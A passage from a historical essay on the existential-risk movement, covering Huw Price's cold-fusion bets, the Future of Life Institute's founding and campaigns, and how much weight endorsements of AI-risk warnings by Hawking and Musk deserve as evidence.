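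The answer depends just as much on whether the study would help. If it had only a one in 1,000 chance of averting the loss, it would be worth at most £1 million, even if the risk were certainly real, and so never more than it cost. Price writes at length about how bad a disaster might be and how likely a claim is to be true, but much less about the chance that research would prevent the harm. That chance is especially hard to estimate for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Funders also have other studies to choose from, so a study can be worth more than it costs and still not be the best one to fund.

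Price proposed his own threshold of 5% for cold fusion, arguing that nobody should ignore a one in 20 chance of new physics, let alone of a clean source of energy. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) set a much stricter standard for AI that might threaten humanity. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from such AI. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. The shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold, and its crew of seven died.

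The 5% is how likely a claim must be before anyone looks into it, while the one in 10 million is how much danger people should accept from a technology in use. A low bar for looking into a claim is easier to defend, because looking takes little effort. A low bar for restricting a technology needs a further argument, since people would also lose whatever good the technology might have done.

### Pascal's mugging

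This reasoning seems to justify studying almost anything, provided someone claims a large enough loss. If the loss in the example were £1,000 trillion instead of £1 billion, the study would be worth its cost if the probability were above one in 100 million, and hardly anyone can be that sure a strange claim is false. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imagined unarmed mugger who promises such a large reward for the victim's wallet that the victim calculates it is worth handing over. Existential risk research is especially open to the objection because some of its supporters count everyone who might ever live among the losses.

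Price addressed the objection in 2023, in his reply to a *Nature* editorial about AI. He called it reasonable, and said that any practical answer would have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He added that the objection was irrelevant to AI, because people were claiming probabilities of disaster that were "very far from tiny".

If those probabilities are sound, his second reply succeeds, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is plainly worth studying. But they are judgements, not measured frequencies. Price accepts this, and points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to go on either and that decision-makers often have nothing better. In the interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he called the risks from AI and from synthetic biology "non negligible" and guessed that each lay between zero and 10% over the century, while warning that he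 was a philosopher who relied on better-informed people. Because that range starts at zero, it is a weak defence against the mugger.

Relying on experts is also difficult when a subject has a bad reputation. If Price is right about reputation traps, many recognised experts will have avoided the subject, and outsiders won't accept those who work on it as experts. By 2023 he could cite leading AI scientists who shared the concern. But in 2012 none of CSER's first advisers held a post in computer science, so the founders were asking people to trust their general standing instead.

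### Cold fusion and Andrea Rossi

If a good reputation can get people to consider true claims, it can do the same for false ones. Price's years of arguing that scientists should take cold fusion seriously are the best test of this worry.

In March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a news conference that they had found evidence of nuclear fusion in a simple apparatus. They had loaded palladium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and claimed that the metal gave off more heat than any chemical process could explain. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. Within months the subject was disreputable, though a small group of researchers carried on.

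In 2011 an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have a cold fusion reactor, the E-Cat, that produced useful amounts of heat. Price heard about it from a physicist friend, who joked on Facebook about how many laws of physics were being broken in Italy. The joke also referred to a team of physicists who had reported particles travelling faster than light. The friend thought their result was more likely to be right than Rossi's, because they were respectable scientists and Rossi had a chequered past. Price thought Rossi's claim was more likely, because it required only an unknown way of releasing energy that everyone agrees is there. They bet a dinner on it. The faster-than-light result soon turned out to come from a loose optical cable, so the friend's trust in respectable scientists had misled him.

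By the end of 2015 Price thought Rossi was doing well. In his *Aeon* essay he cited two reports by Swedish and Italian physicists who had tested the device, a US patent, and a long trial of a larger plant in Florida. Rossi also had the backing of Tom Darden, an established American investor. Price said the evidence wasn't conclusive and that fraud or error was still possible. But he suspected that cold fusion was already escaping the reputation trap and would soon be mainstream.

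Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, attacked Price's essay in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015). He argued that cold fusion was rejected because scientists repeatedly failed to reproduce it, not because of its reputation, and that nobody had detected the gamma rays such reactions should produce. He also thought scientists had a strong incentive to work on cold fusion despite the supposed reputation trap, since the first to confirm it would win a Nobel Prize. Coyne admitted that the physics was beyond him and that he was deferring to the scientific consensus. Price says this kind of deference sustains a reputation trap.

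Coyne's more specific objection to the tests drew on a 2014 article by Ethan Siegel, a physicist and science writer who had examined one of the reports. According to Siegel, Rossi had helped to load the reactor's fuel, start the reactor, shut it down and remove the fuel. Several of the testers had worked on Rossi's devices before, and one was a longtime collaborator. Price had told his readers that the testers' scientific credentials were "not in doubt", but good credentials don't make a test independent. As Coyne noted, the magazine introduced Price as a Cambridge professor and CSER's academic director, so readers saw Rossi's claims associated with Cambridge, whether or not Price intended that.

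The Florida trial ended in the spring of 2016. Price reports that the expert in charge of validating it found many times more heat coming out than energy going in. Darden's company, Industrial Heat, didn't believe the result and refused to pay the $89 million success fee Rossi said it owed him. Rossi sued, then dropped the case in 2017 as part of an out-of-court settlement. That November, Price went to Stockholm to see a new version of the E-Cat and met Rossi, but neither the demonstration nor the evidence from the lawsuit gave him much confidence.

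In March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not made his case even to a modest standard, and that there was evidence of dishonesty, especially towards Industrial Heat. He still thought there was "some reason" to believe that Rossi had something. By then he had made bets at long odds with several of his critics. Price would win if, within three years, either Rossi or another inventor, Robert Godes of Brillouin Energy in California, produced evidence that his device was more likely than not to work. The proceeds would go to research on existential risk. Price expected to win because of Godes, but in mid-2019 three physicists acting as judges decided that neither man had produced strong enough evidence.

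Price still held to his main point, that cold fusion deserved a look, and the judges were more open to this than some of his opponents had been. Scientists can consider a claim without endorsing it, and Price argues that those who refuse to consider it are at fault even if it turns out to be false, just as a reckless driver is at fault even if nobody gets hurt. His critics mostly agreed that a small chance of a huge benefit can be worth investigating, but they thought the chance that cold fusion was real was far too small. Some of them had links to Silicon Valley's rationalist community, where many people already worried about AI, so accepting this kind of argument for AI risk, another disreputable subject, evidently did not commit them to accepting it for cold fusion.

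Price had trouble keeping to the distinction himself. He hoped for more from Rossi in 2015 and from Godes in 2019 than the judges thought the evidence could support. In 2022 he put the chance that a Japanese company, Clean Planet, had a working device at 80% or more. Someone who has worked hard to look past a subject's bad reputation may come to trust it too much. He has continued to defend his interest in cold fusion. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2025) treat it as a case study in how scientists exclude a field, and point to a modest revival with government funding in America and Europe.

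Google contributed to that revival by spending about 10 million dollars on cold fusion research at several universities and laboratories. In 2019 the researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effect, but that more work was needed before anyone could rule it out. Price quotes Carl Gotzmer, a US Navy scientist, who said that this paper prompted his group to organise its own investigation, and that others had thought the subject a "career ender". The European Union gave two teams a total of about 9.7 million euros, and its description of one project mentioned Google's work.

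CSER's founders had hoped that Cambridge's name would work in much the same way as Google's did for cold fusion. Because Google was reputable, its work on a disreputable subject made others more willing to study it, even though Google's researchers had not found what they were looking for. Google's involvement did not make the claim of cold fusion any more likely to be true.

Independent experts can test a cold fusion device by measuring its heat to see whether it gives out more energy than it takes in, and a backer can refuse to pay if the results are unconvincing. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether a future AI system will destroy humanity. If a respected centre endorsed a mistaken warning about this, the mistake could go uncorrected for a long time. In 2015 Price asked whether scientists could avoid harmful reputation traps without "opening the floodgates" to bad ideas, and answered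 that he wasn't sure.

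## What was founded at MIT, and how far was MIT itself involved?

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 as an independent non-profit, and it has never been a department or research centre of MIT. One founder, Max Tegmark, was a physics professor at MIT, and the group launched FLI in an MIT lecture hall that May. According to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, FLI is a non-profit corporation under Pennsylvania law and has been exempt from federal income tax since 2014, so American donors can deduct their gifts.

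### The founders and the launch

Tegmark was the only founder with a post at MIT. Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist, taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Jaan Tallinn had helped found CSER two years earlier. Viktoriya Krakovna later became a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Meia Chita-Tegmark became a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University, near Boston.

In its first tax filing, FLI named Tegmark as president, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, Krakovna as secretary, and Aguirre and Tallinn as directors. None of them drew a salary. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which summarises the filings, puts FLI's income for 2014 at $201,329 and its spending at $22,410, which would not have paid one junior researcher for a year.

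The launch was on the evening of Saturday 24 May 2014. In *FLI launch event @ MIT*, Tegmark (2014) described it as a discussion of the benefits and risks of future technology. Alan Alda, an actor who had also worked on the television series *Scientific American Frontiers*, moderated. George Church and Ting Wu, both geneticists at Harvard Medical School, covered synthetic biology and personal genetics. Andrew McAfee, who studied digital business at MIT, spoke about the wealth and inequality that new machines might bring. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at MIT, discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Tallinn discussed long-term AI and the singularity.

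Biology had as large a place on the programme as AI, and none of the speakers was an AI researcher. Tegmark and Church, as well as Tallinn, linked FLI to CSER, since both were among CSER's first advisers. A week later, CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) welcomed FLI and reported that the panel on FLI's first evening had also discussed how scientists can advocate for safe technological progress.

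### What MIT contributed

MIT contributed mainly by employing Tegmark. He was known as a cosmologist when he helped to found FLI, and only later moved much of his research to AI. An established professor can usually take up an outside cause without the university's endorsement, and Tegmark took no pay from FLI until 2022. His title also gave FLI some of the standing that CSER's founders had hoped to get from Cambridge, although MIT itself had not agreed to anything comparable.

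Otherwise, MIT was mostly an occasional host in the 2010s. Elon Musk made widely quoted remarks about AI there in October 2014. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 review mentions talks by Tegmark to MIT Effective Altruism and at an MIT conference, but he also spoke at Harvard, to its effective altruists and to an astrophysics colloquium. In February 2016 he and three others organized a workshop on how AI was affecting society. According to Bates, in *Computers Gone Wild*, they held it at Harvard Law School, where the participants discussed jobs, the use of algorithms in legal decisions, and autonomous weapons. FLI held its two best-known meetings of the decade in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar in California.

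Volunteers did much of the early work. FLI reported no spending on salaries before 2021, though it may have paid some people as contractors. By the end of 2016 it had enough volunteers to need someone to organise them, and David Stanley introduced himself as FLI's project and volunteer coordinator in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), a podcast on the year's work.

The Future of Life Institute has since moved away from MIT. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington, with other staff working remotely. Tegmark, still a professor at MIT, is now the main link between the two.

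### How others described the link

Even people who knew the founders could overstate the connection to MIT. Shortly before the launch, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute announced an event by "the Future of Life Institute at MIT". It also called Alda, Church and Wilczek board members, but they were presumably advisers, since FLI's filing for that year lists only the five founders as officers and directors. CSER's notice more accurately placed FLI in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and did not mention MIT.

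Journalists tended to link MIT to FLI through Tegmark. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* introduced him as an MIT professor and as FLI's co-founder. Both descriptions were correct, but a reader who saw them within a few lines of each other could easily suppose that MIT was behind the institute. In an October 2022 profile of Tegmark for the news site Vox, Bryan Walsh grouped FLI with other institutions that had taken "both a scholarly and an activist lens" to existential catastrophe, which blurred the difference between a university centre and a campaigning charity. MIT News quoted this passage when it publicised the profile. MIT was evidently content to share the attention that Tegmark's work at FLI attracted, though it had no formal responsibility for that work.

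The association could also be embarrassing. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. *Expo*'s English headline called FLI a "nonprofit run by MIT professor", though MIT had no power to approve or refuse the grant. Tegmark replied that FLI had learned of the newspaper's positions only while checking the grant, a few months after the offer, and had then revoked the offer at once.

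These few examples can't show how most readers understood the link, but they suggest that FLI had no need to claim MIT's backing, because other people attached MIT's name to it.

### A charity and a university centre compared

FLI got going much faster than CSER. It held its first conference within eight months of its launch, and on 1 July 2015 it announced grants to 37 research teams, two months before CSER's first postdoctoral researcher started work. A large gift from Musk explains much of this, and a similar gift might have sped CSER up too. But FLI could also accept money and decide how to spend it without first finding a host within a university.

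CSER hired its own researchers and had to worry about their supervision and careers, while FLI mostly left such matters to the universities whose researchers it funded. This let FLI support far more people than it could have employed, and in fields where it had no expertise. But unlike CSER, it did not build up a lasting group of scholars, and the papers from its grants added to the reputations of other institutions.

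Unlike CSER, which was always an applicant for money, FLI could decide which applicants to support. This became much more important after 2021, when a gift of cryptocurrency from the programmer Vitalik Buterin made FLI rich. In 2025 more than half of FLI's spending, $26.7 million, went to other charities. CSER's entire three-year grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation had been about a tenth of that amount.

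This freedom left FLI with weaker outside supervision than CSER, whose founders had to persuade a university and outside funders. Ten years after FLI's launch, all the board members in its filing for 2024 were founders. Nearly all of its income in 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI did use peer review to choose its research grants, and it had scientific advisers, who in 2015 included Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. But an advisory board can't normally overrule the directors.

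CSER's work also formed part of Cambridge's assessment under the Research Excellence Framework, in which Britain's public funding bodies grade universities on their research and its effects in the wider world. For the 2021 exercise, the university submitted a case study called *Existential Risk* to the philosophy faculty's assessors. *Existential Risk* credits the centre's "research and lobbying activity" with making governments and AI businesses pay more attention to existential risk. CSER staff had helped to create a group of MPs and peers concerned with future generations, advised on the drafting of a bill, made submissions to the European Commission and contributed to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

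A university centre could clearly try to influence politics, and Cambridge was proud that CSER did. The exercise counted such effects only if a university could trace them to its research. Cambridge, for example, traced the parliamentary group to a 2018 journal article that had recommended one. This requirement kept CSER's political work close to its scholarship, but gave the university little reason to value a petition or a film that was not based on an academic paper.

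Universities write these case studies to earn credit and money, so they have a reason to overstate their own influence. Cambridge named FLI as one of the bodies CSER had influenced, describing it as "volunteer-run" and listing it with non-academic organisations. Its evidence was a testimonial from FLI's president, Tegmark, who was well placed to know but was not an independent source, because he had been one of CSER's first advisers.

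FLI could make demands in its own name. American law forbids a charity of its kind to support candidates for office and limits its lobbying, but allows it to publish open letters, make films and argue for a cause. A centre at Cambridge or MIT that called for a halt to a line of research would have found it much harder to speak only for itself, since colleagues elsewhere in the university might be doing that research. Individual academics could sign what they liked, and many signed FLI's letters.

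The two forms also worked well together. In September 2015 FLI and CSER held a joint event at Policy Exchange, a London think tank, where Huw Price, Russell, Nick Bostrom and others discussed AI safety before an audience that included many members of parliament. At that time both organisations wanted AI researchers to pay more attention to safety.

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

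The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had campaigned for years before the letter that made it famous. In 2015 it published a call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, signed by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google, among others. The head of an AI laboratory could support such a ban fairly easily, because the laboratory's future did not depend on selling these weapons. According to FLI's *Our history*, the institute mobilised 3,700 scientists in 2017 in support of a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons. That November it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small armed drones.

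In its March 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI addressed the laboratories' main work, calling on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a couple of weeks earlier. Developers were to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments should impose the pause if they refused. Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading researchers in modern AI, signed the letter and defended the six-month pause. Musk also signed, but correctly predicted that the leading developers would ignore it.

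Not all the signatories shared FLI's reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was mainly worried about AI-generated propaganda, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, doubted that six months was the best idea. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, objected that the letter rested on questionable assumptions and served the priorities of FLI's supporters at the expense of people AI was already harming. A more modest request to the laboratories would not have answered her complaint, which was about FLI's choice of problems.

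In October 2025 FLI went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Unlike a six-month pause, this ban could last indefinitely. Bengio signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also signed, as did Wilczek, who had spoken at FLI's launch. Signatories from outside science included Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Prince Harry.

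The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now describes its purpose in the language of a campaign. In its accounts for 2025, it kept the mission it had announced in 2014, to support research and develop "optimistic visions of the future". But in its FAQ, it gives its mission as "to advocate for a human future" and calls the present course of AI development reckless. It accepts no donations from AI companies and denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism. In 2015, it reported that three of its founders had spoken at effective altruist conferences. Giving a talk doesn't make a speaker a member, but FLI was plainly less concerned then about keeping its distance.

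An organisation that wants to prohibit the laboratories' most ambitious work can't easily present itself to them as a neutral host. But the pause letter alone doesn't explain this change. FLI held large meetings of AI researchers in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and its published history shows no later such meeting before the letter appeared. The 2015 meeting was for AI researchers and other experts to agree on what research to do. FLI's 2026 conference in New Orleans brought together technologists, ethicists, policymakers and religious leaders to set goals for a "pro-human" movement.

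Politicians do not seem to have minded the loss of neutrality. Tegmark spoke at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, and briefed members of a House task force on deepfakes in April 2024. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from harmful AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. FLI has spent accordingly, with $5.8 million going to marketing and communications in 2025, more than the $5.0 million it spent on payroll.

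## What did Hawking, Musk and other well-known advocates add?

The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were far more famous than anyone who founded CSER or FLI. In 2014 both warned the public that AI might threaten humanity, reaching many people who had never heard of either organisation. Eminent scientists had already given similar warnings about nuclear war, and had found that a famous name could both help and harm a cause.

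### Einstein, Russell and Sagan

In July 1955, less than three months after Albert Einstein's death, Bertrand Russell held a press conference in London to launch a manifesto that both men had signed. Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) quotes Joseph Rotblat, another signatory, who called the manifesto the last message from "the symbol of the great heights the human intellect can reach". Nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes.

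In Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the signatories also appealed to the authority of other experts, writing that "the best authorities are unanimous" that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They reported that experts' opinions depended only on how much they knew, not on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". If this was right, it was a strong argument, because people with opposed politics are unlikely to be copying each other. But the signatories did not name the experts or explain how they had learned the experts' views.

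The list of signatories was better evidence. It included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist, and Hermann Muller, an American geneticist. Beard and Torres note that Muller had discovered that radiation causes mutations, so he knew a good deal about one of the dangers. Both men had evidently read the text critically before signing, because they attached reservations. Joliot-Curie wanted to specify that mankind should renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", and Muller wanted any reduction in armaments to be balanced.

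The astronomer Carl Sagan relied more heavily on his own fame. He had won a Pulitzer Prize and presented *Cosmos*, then the most-watched science series in television history. On 30 October 1983 he introduced the public to "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine that went to more than 10 million Americans. He warned that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and cool the Earth, destroying crops and causing famine. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, the journal *Science* had accepted a paper on the theory by Sagan and four colleagues but did not publish it until 23 December. Other scientists therefore could not look up the published calculations until nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article.

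The *Parade* article appeared on the eve of a conference in Washington where Sagan was a main speaker. According to *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the organisers had hired a public relations agency six months earlier, in April. The magazine called the campaign "well-orchestrated", a term Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later used approvingly about CSER's publicity in 2012.

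Sagan knew the research well but contributed little of the science, according to the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors. Three of his co-authors worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and needed his help with its director, who was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration. One of them telephoned Sagan, who got the director to drop his objections. In 1984 Sagan debated nuclear winter before Congress, and Pope John Paul II later invited him to discuss it.

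Sagan had studied the atmospheres of other planets, so he was well qualified to judge what dust might do to the Earth's. But in *Nuclear Winter*, published in *Parade*, Sagan (1983) also gave his opinion on military strategy. He pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities with at least 100,000 people, and concluded that the great powers had far more weapons than they needed for deterrence. He may have been right, but his work on atmospheres gave him no special authority on deterrence. A reader who trusted him on dust could easily have trusted him on strategy too, without noticing that he had left his field.

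Sagan's prominence also made the theory easier to attack. The public came to associate it with him alone, so their feelings about him affected what they thought of the research. Some scientists resented his use of his fame for advocacy, and the columnist William F. Buckley Jr. mocked him for arrogance. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that supporters of Reagan's planned missile defence system attacked Sagan first and then science in general. Sagan probably made the criticism worse by concentrating on the most extreme predictions in public. Still, other scientists could check his group's work, and within three years several had published their own climate simulations.

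### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Hawking's best-known early warning about AI was an article in *The Independent*, a British newspaper, on 1 May 2014. He wrote it with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) started from a new film in which Johnny Depp plays a rogue AI. They wrote that creating AI would be the greatest event in human history, and perhaps the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They added that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all.

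The authors gave no probability of disaster. The closest they came to a date was in imagining a message from aliens who would arrive in "a few decades". They wrote that people would not just reply that they would leave the lights on, but that this was roughly how people were treating AI. They also wrote that little serious research was under way outside non-profit institutes such as CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. FLI's launch event was still more than three weeks away.

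All four authors had ties to these institutes. The University of Cambridge (2014) announced that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were on CSER's advisory board. Tegmark was also a founder of FLI, and Wilczek spoke at its launch. The Independent printed a note on each author that mentioned professorships, prizes and books but none of these connections. The Future of Humanity Institute then told its readers that the four scientists had cited its work, although they had only named the institute and had not discussed its research.

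Most of the attention went to Hawking. The newspaper began its headline with his name, and TechRadar titled its report *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, though the text named all four authors. Russell, the only AI researcher among them, appeared in neither headline. The Huffington Post had published an almost identical version of the newspaper piece in April, and a blog quoted that version under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. Journalists had made the same comparison when they reported on CSER in 2012.

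Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. He defines a superintelligence as something that would be better than people at pursuing almost any goal. As Pueyo summarises the argument, the first such machine would probably bring about either the best or the worst outcome imaginable, depending on its goals, and its makers could cause a catastrophe just by specifying those goals badly. In August Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*.

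Musk had already invested in AI research, and in June he spoke about those investments on the business channel CNBC, as Scripps News' *Elon Musk on AI* recalled in the autumn. He made his most famous remark on 24 October, at a symposium at MIT. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* describes the event as a celebration of the aerospace department's centenary, with nine astronauts among the guests. Musk gave an interview there, and an audience member then asked him what he thought about AI, according to the technology news site Silicon Republic.

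Musk's answer was more hedged than many reports of it. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes it at length. Musk said that "if I had to guess" at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI. He was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some regulation, perhaps national and international. He then compared AI developers to a man in a story who summons a demon and is sure he can control it. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had issued his warning "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had presented it as a guess.

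By 2015 journalists were listing Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, with Hawking and Musk among those who had warned about superintelligent machines. Scroll.in did so in an article republished from the business site Quartz, whose reporter had visited FHI. The researchers there were calmer than their famous allies. Daniel Dewey, who studied machine superintelligence, said that what engineers were then doing with machine learning was "really not scary". He said that he and his colleagues spent no time trying to make the public afraid, though people often assumed they wanted to.

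*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, said both sides of the superintelligence debate were being caricatured because people were arguing on blogs and in the popular press instead of in peer-reviewed journals. Headlines promised either doom or a reprieve from it. Many more people must have read Musk's tweet about Bostrom's long, careful book than the book itself.

### Attention, access, money and cover

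Famous advocates could give a small research centre several things it lacked, including attention. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* remarked that when Musk worries about AI, "the world listens". ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat* says that his views "first went viral" with the MIT symposium. These are journalists' impressions, and neither piece offers a count of articles or a poll.

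A count of articles would need careful handling because some outlets repeated the same news. Kedmey's piece for *Time* relied on a report in *The Washington Post*, and *Fortune* then republished it, so three outlets covered the same few sentences. It would also be hard to separate the influence of Hawking and Musk from that of a Hollywood film, Bostrom's book and progress in AI, which all came at about the same time. By Sundaram and Mani's count, interest among academics had started to grow several years before the MIT symposium.

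Publicity about the danger did not always reach the people studying it. In 2015 the Quartz reporter still found researchers at Oxford and Cambridge working "in relative obscurity", and Martin Rees called them a very small community for the range of problems they faced. Most of the attention went to AI, although Rees was more worried about biotechnology. Beard and Torres quote Bostrom's warning about a "good-story bias", which leads people to dismiss a dull scenario as far-fetched because they have seen so many exciting ones. Celebrity warnings about demons are likely to make this bias worse.

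Fame can also give advocates access to government officials, as it did for Sagan. The Quartz reporter gave campaigning by Rees and others much of the credit for the US government's 2014 decision to stop funding research that made flu viruses more dangerous. The article offers no evidence for that claim, but Rees, a member of the House of Lords, could get a hearing from officials. Musk also contributed money, giving $10 million to FLI in 2015.

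For a young academic, the protection of well-known advocates may have mattered as much as any of this. Sagan had protected colleagues at NASA who could not safely have defended the nuclear winter theory on their own. A researcher whose head of department thought AI risk was science fiction could now reply that Hawking and Russell took it seriously. This would make the researcher's interest look less eccentric, though it would not show that the subject was sound.

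Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, used a similar defence in print. In his paper on superintelligence and economic growth, he admitted that the idea "might seem fanciful", but noted that recognised scholars and leading figures in the AI industry had endorsed it and that Oxford and Cambridge had institutes studying it. He disagreed, however, with much of what those scholars believed. Bostrom had suggested that superintelligent machines would make the economy so large that even a minute share of it would be a fortune. Pueyo replied that food might remain scarce while online business boomed, and that rising prices could then prevent people with a minute share from feeding themselves. He also objected that most authors treated the danger as a technical problem and ignored the economic system in which companies were developing AI.

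Pueyo cited the endorsements as a reason to examine the subject, and then criticised the leading book on it, by Bostrom. This was close to what CSER's founders had hoped for. A reader who took the endorsements as proof that Bostrom was right would have had less reason to look for weaknesses in his book.

### How much is an endorsement worth as evidence?

An endorsement is evidence for a claim if the endorser is more likely to support the claim when it is true than when it is false. The evidence is stronger when that difference is larger.

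In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and an eminent scientist endorses 40% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false, so the scientist endorses 40 true claims and 180 false ones. Since 40 of the 220 endorsed claims are true, an endorsement should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 18%.

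The same calculation is quicker with odds. At 10%, the odds that the claim is true are 1 to 9. An endorsement that is twice as likely if the claim is true than if it is false doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is again about 18%. The reader has good reason to pay more attention to the claim, but it is still much more likely to be false than true.

If each of the four scientists had reached a judgement independently, their endorsements would double the odds four times, from 1:9 to 16:9, and raise the probability to 64%. If three of them would have signed anything the first one signed, their names would add nothing, and the probability would stay at the 18% reached with the first signature. The effect of four signatures on one article must usually lie between these figures.

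There are good reasons to put the 2014 article well below the higher figure. Its signatories endorsed a single text, so they shared any mistake in it. Three of them advised the same centre and would have heard many of the same arguments from the same people. Naff writes in *COSMIC QUEST*, an interview for *The Humanist*, that Tegmark had "rallied" Hawking and the others to give the warning. An organiser naturally approaches people likely to agree, and the public never sees the names of those who decline.

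This kind of selection can make signatures almost worthless as evidence. Suppose an organiser asks 50 eminent scientists to sign, and each decides independently, with the same chances as in the example. If the claim is false, each still has a 20% chance of signing, so the organiser has a better than 99% chance of getting at least four signatures. Learning only that at least four scientists signed should therefore leave the probability of the claim very close to 10%. Nothing suggests that Tegmark approached anything like 50 people. But a reader needs to know how many people an organiser asked, as well as how many agreed, and open letters rarely include the number asked.

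Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* two months before he spoke at MIT, so his remarks were not independent of Bostrom's either. If Bostrom's arguments were mainly what persuaded him, his opinion is evidence that an intelligent reader found them convincing, but it adds no new argument. People who have read the book can assess its arguments directly, so they learn less from Musk's endorsement.

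### Physicists and entrepreneurs as judges of AI

An obvious objection to these warnings is that most of the people who gave them were not AI experts. Hawking and Wilczek were theoretical physicists, and Musk ran companies that made cars and rockets. At least one reader of the 2014 article who already worried about AI gave little weight to the physicists and was impressed only by Russell's name.

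Russell's involvement is a partial answer, since he was an expert in AI. But one expert's signature on an article doesn't show what experts in general believe, and many AI researchers thought the worry was misplaced or premature.

The objection also applies to some of the article's claims more than others. The article states that no physical law prevents particles from performing "even more advanced computations" than human brains do. Physicists are well placed to judge that, but much less able to say when anyone might build such a machine, what goals it would have or whether people could control it. Those were the questions that worried readers, while Hawking's authority mostly supported the claim about physical law, which needed the least support.

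It is less clear who the right experts would have been. AI researchers in 2014 knew how existing systems worked but had never seen a superintelligent one. Pueyo cites a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. This suggests many experts took the possibility seriously, but the forecast doesn't cover what machines would do after matching people. Economists, philosophers and military planners might all have had something to contribute on that question.

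Tegmark defended his concern in a discussion with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher. LeCun argued that it was too early to study how to control a superintelligent machine when nobody knew what form it would take. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark replied that people should think about what might go wrong even if they don't know exactly what it will be. That is a fair reason to think about the problem, but it doesn't address LeCun's doubt about whether such early research could produce anything useful. That question depended on technical details that Tegmark's audience had no way to judge.

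## How were AI researchers drawn in?

AI researchers could judge Tegmark's dispute with LeCun better than Tegmark's audience could, but few had taken part in the early efforts to draw attention to the subject. In January 2015, FLI brought several of the field's leading figures to Puerto Rico for a long weekend meeting. Within ten days of the meeting's end, many of the guests had signed an open letter on the aims of AI research, and Musk had promised FLI $10 million for research that pursued those aims.

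### The Puerto Rico conference

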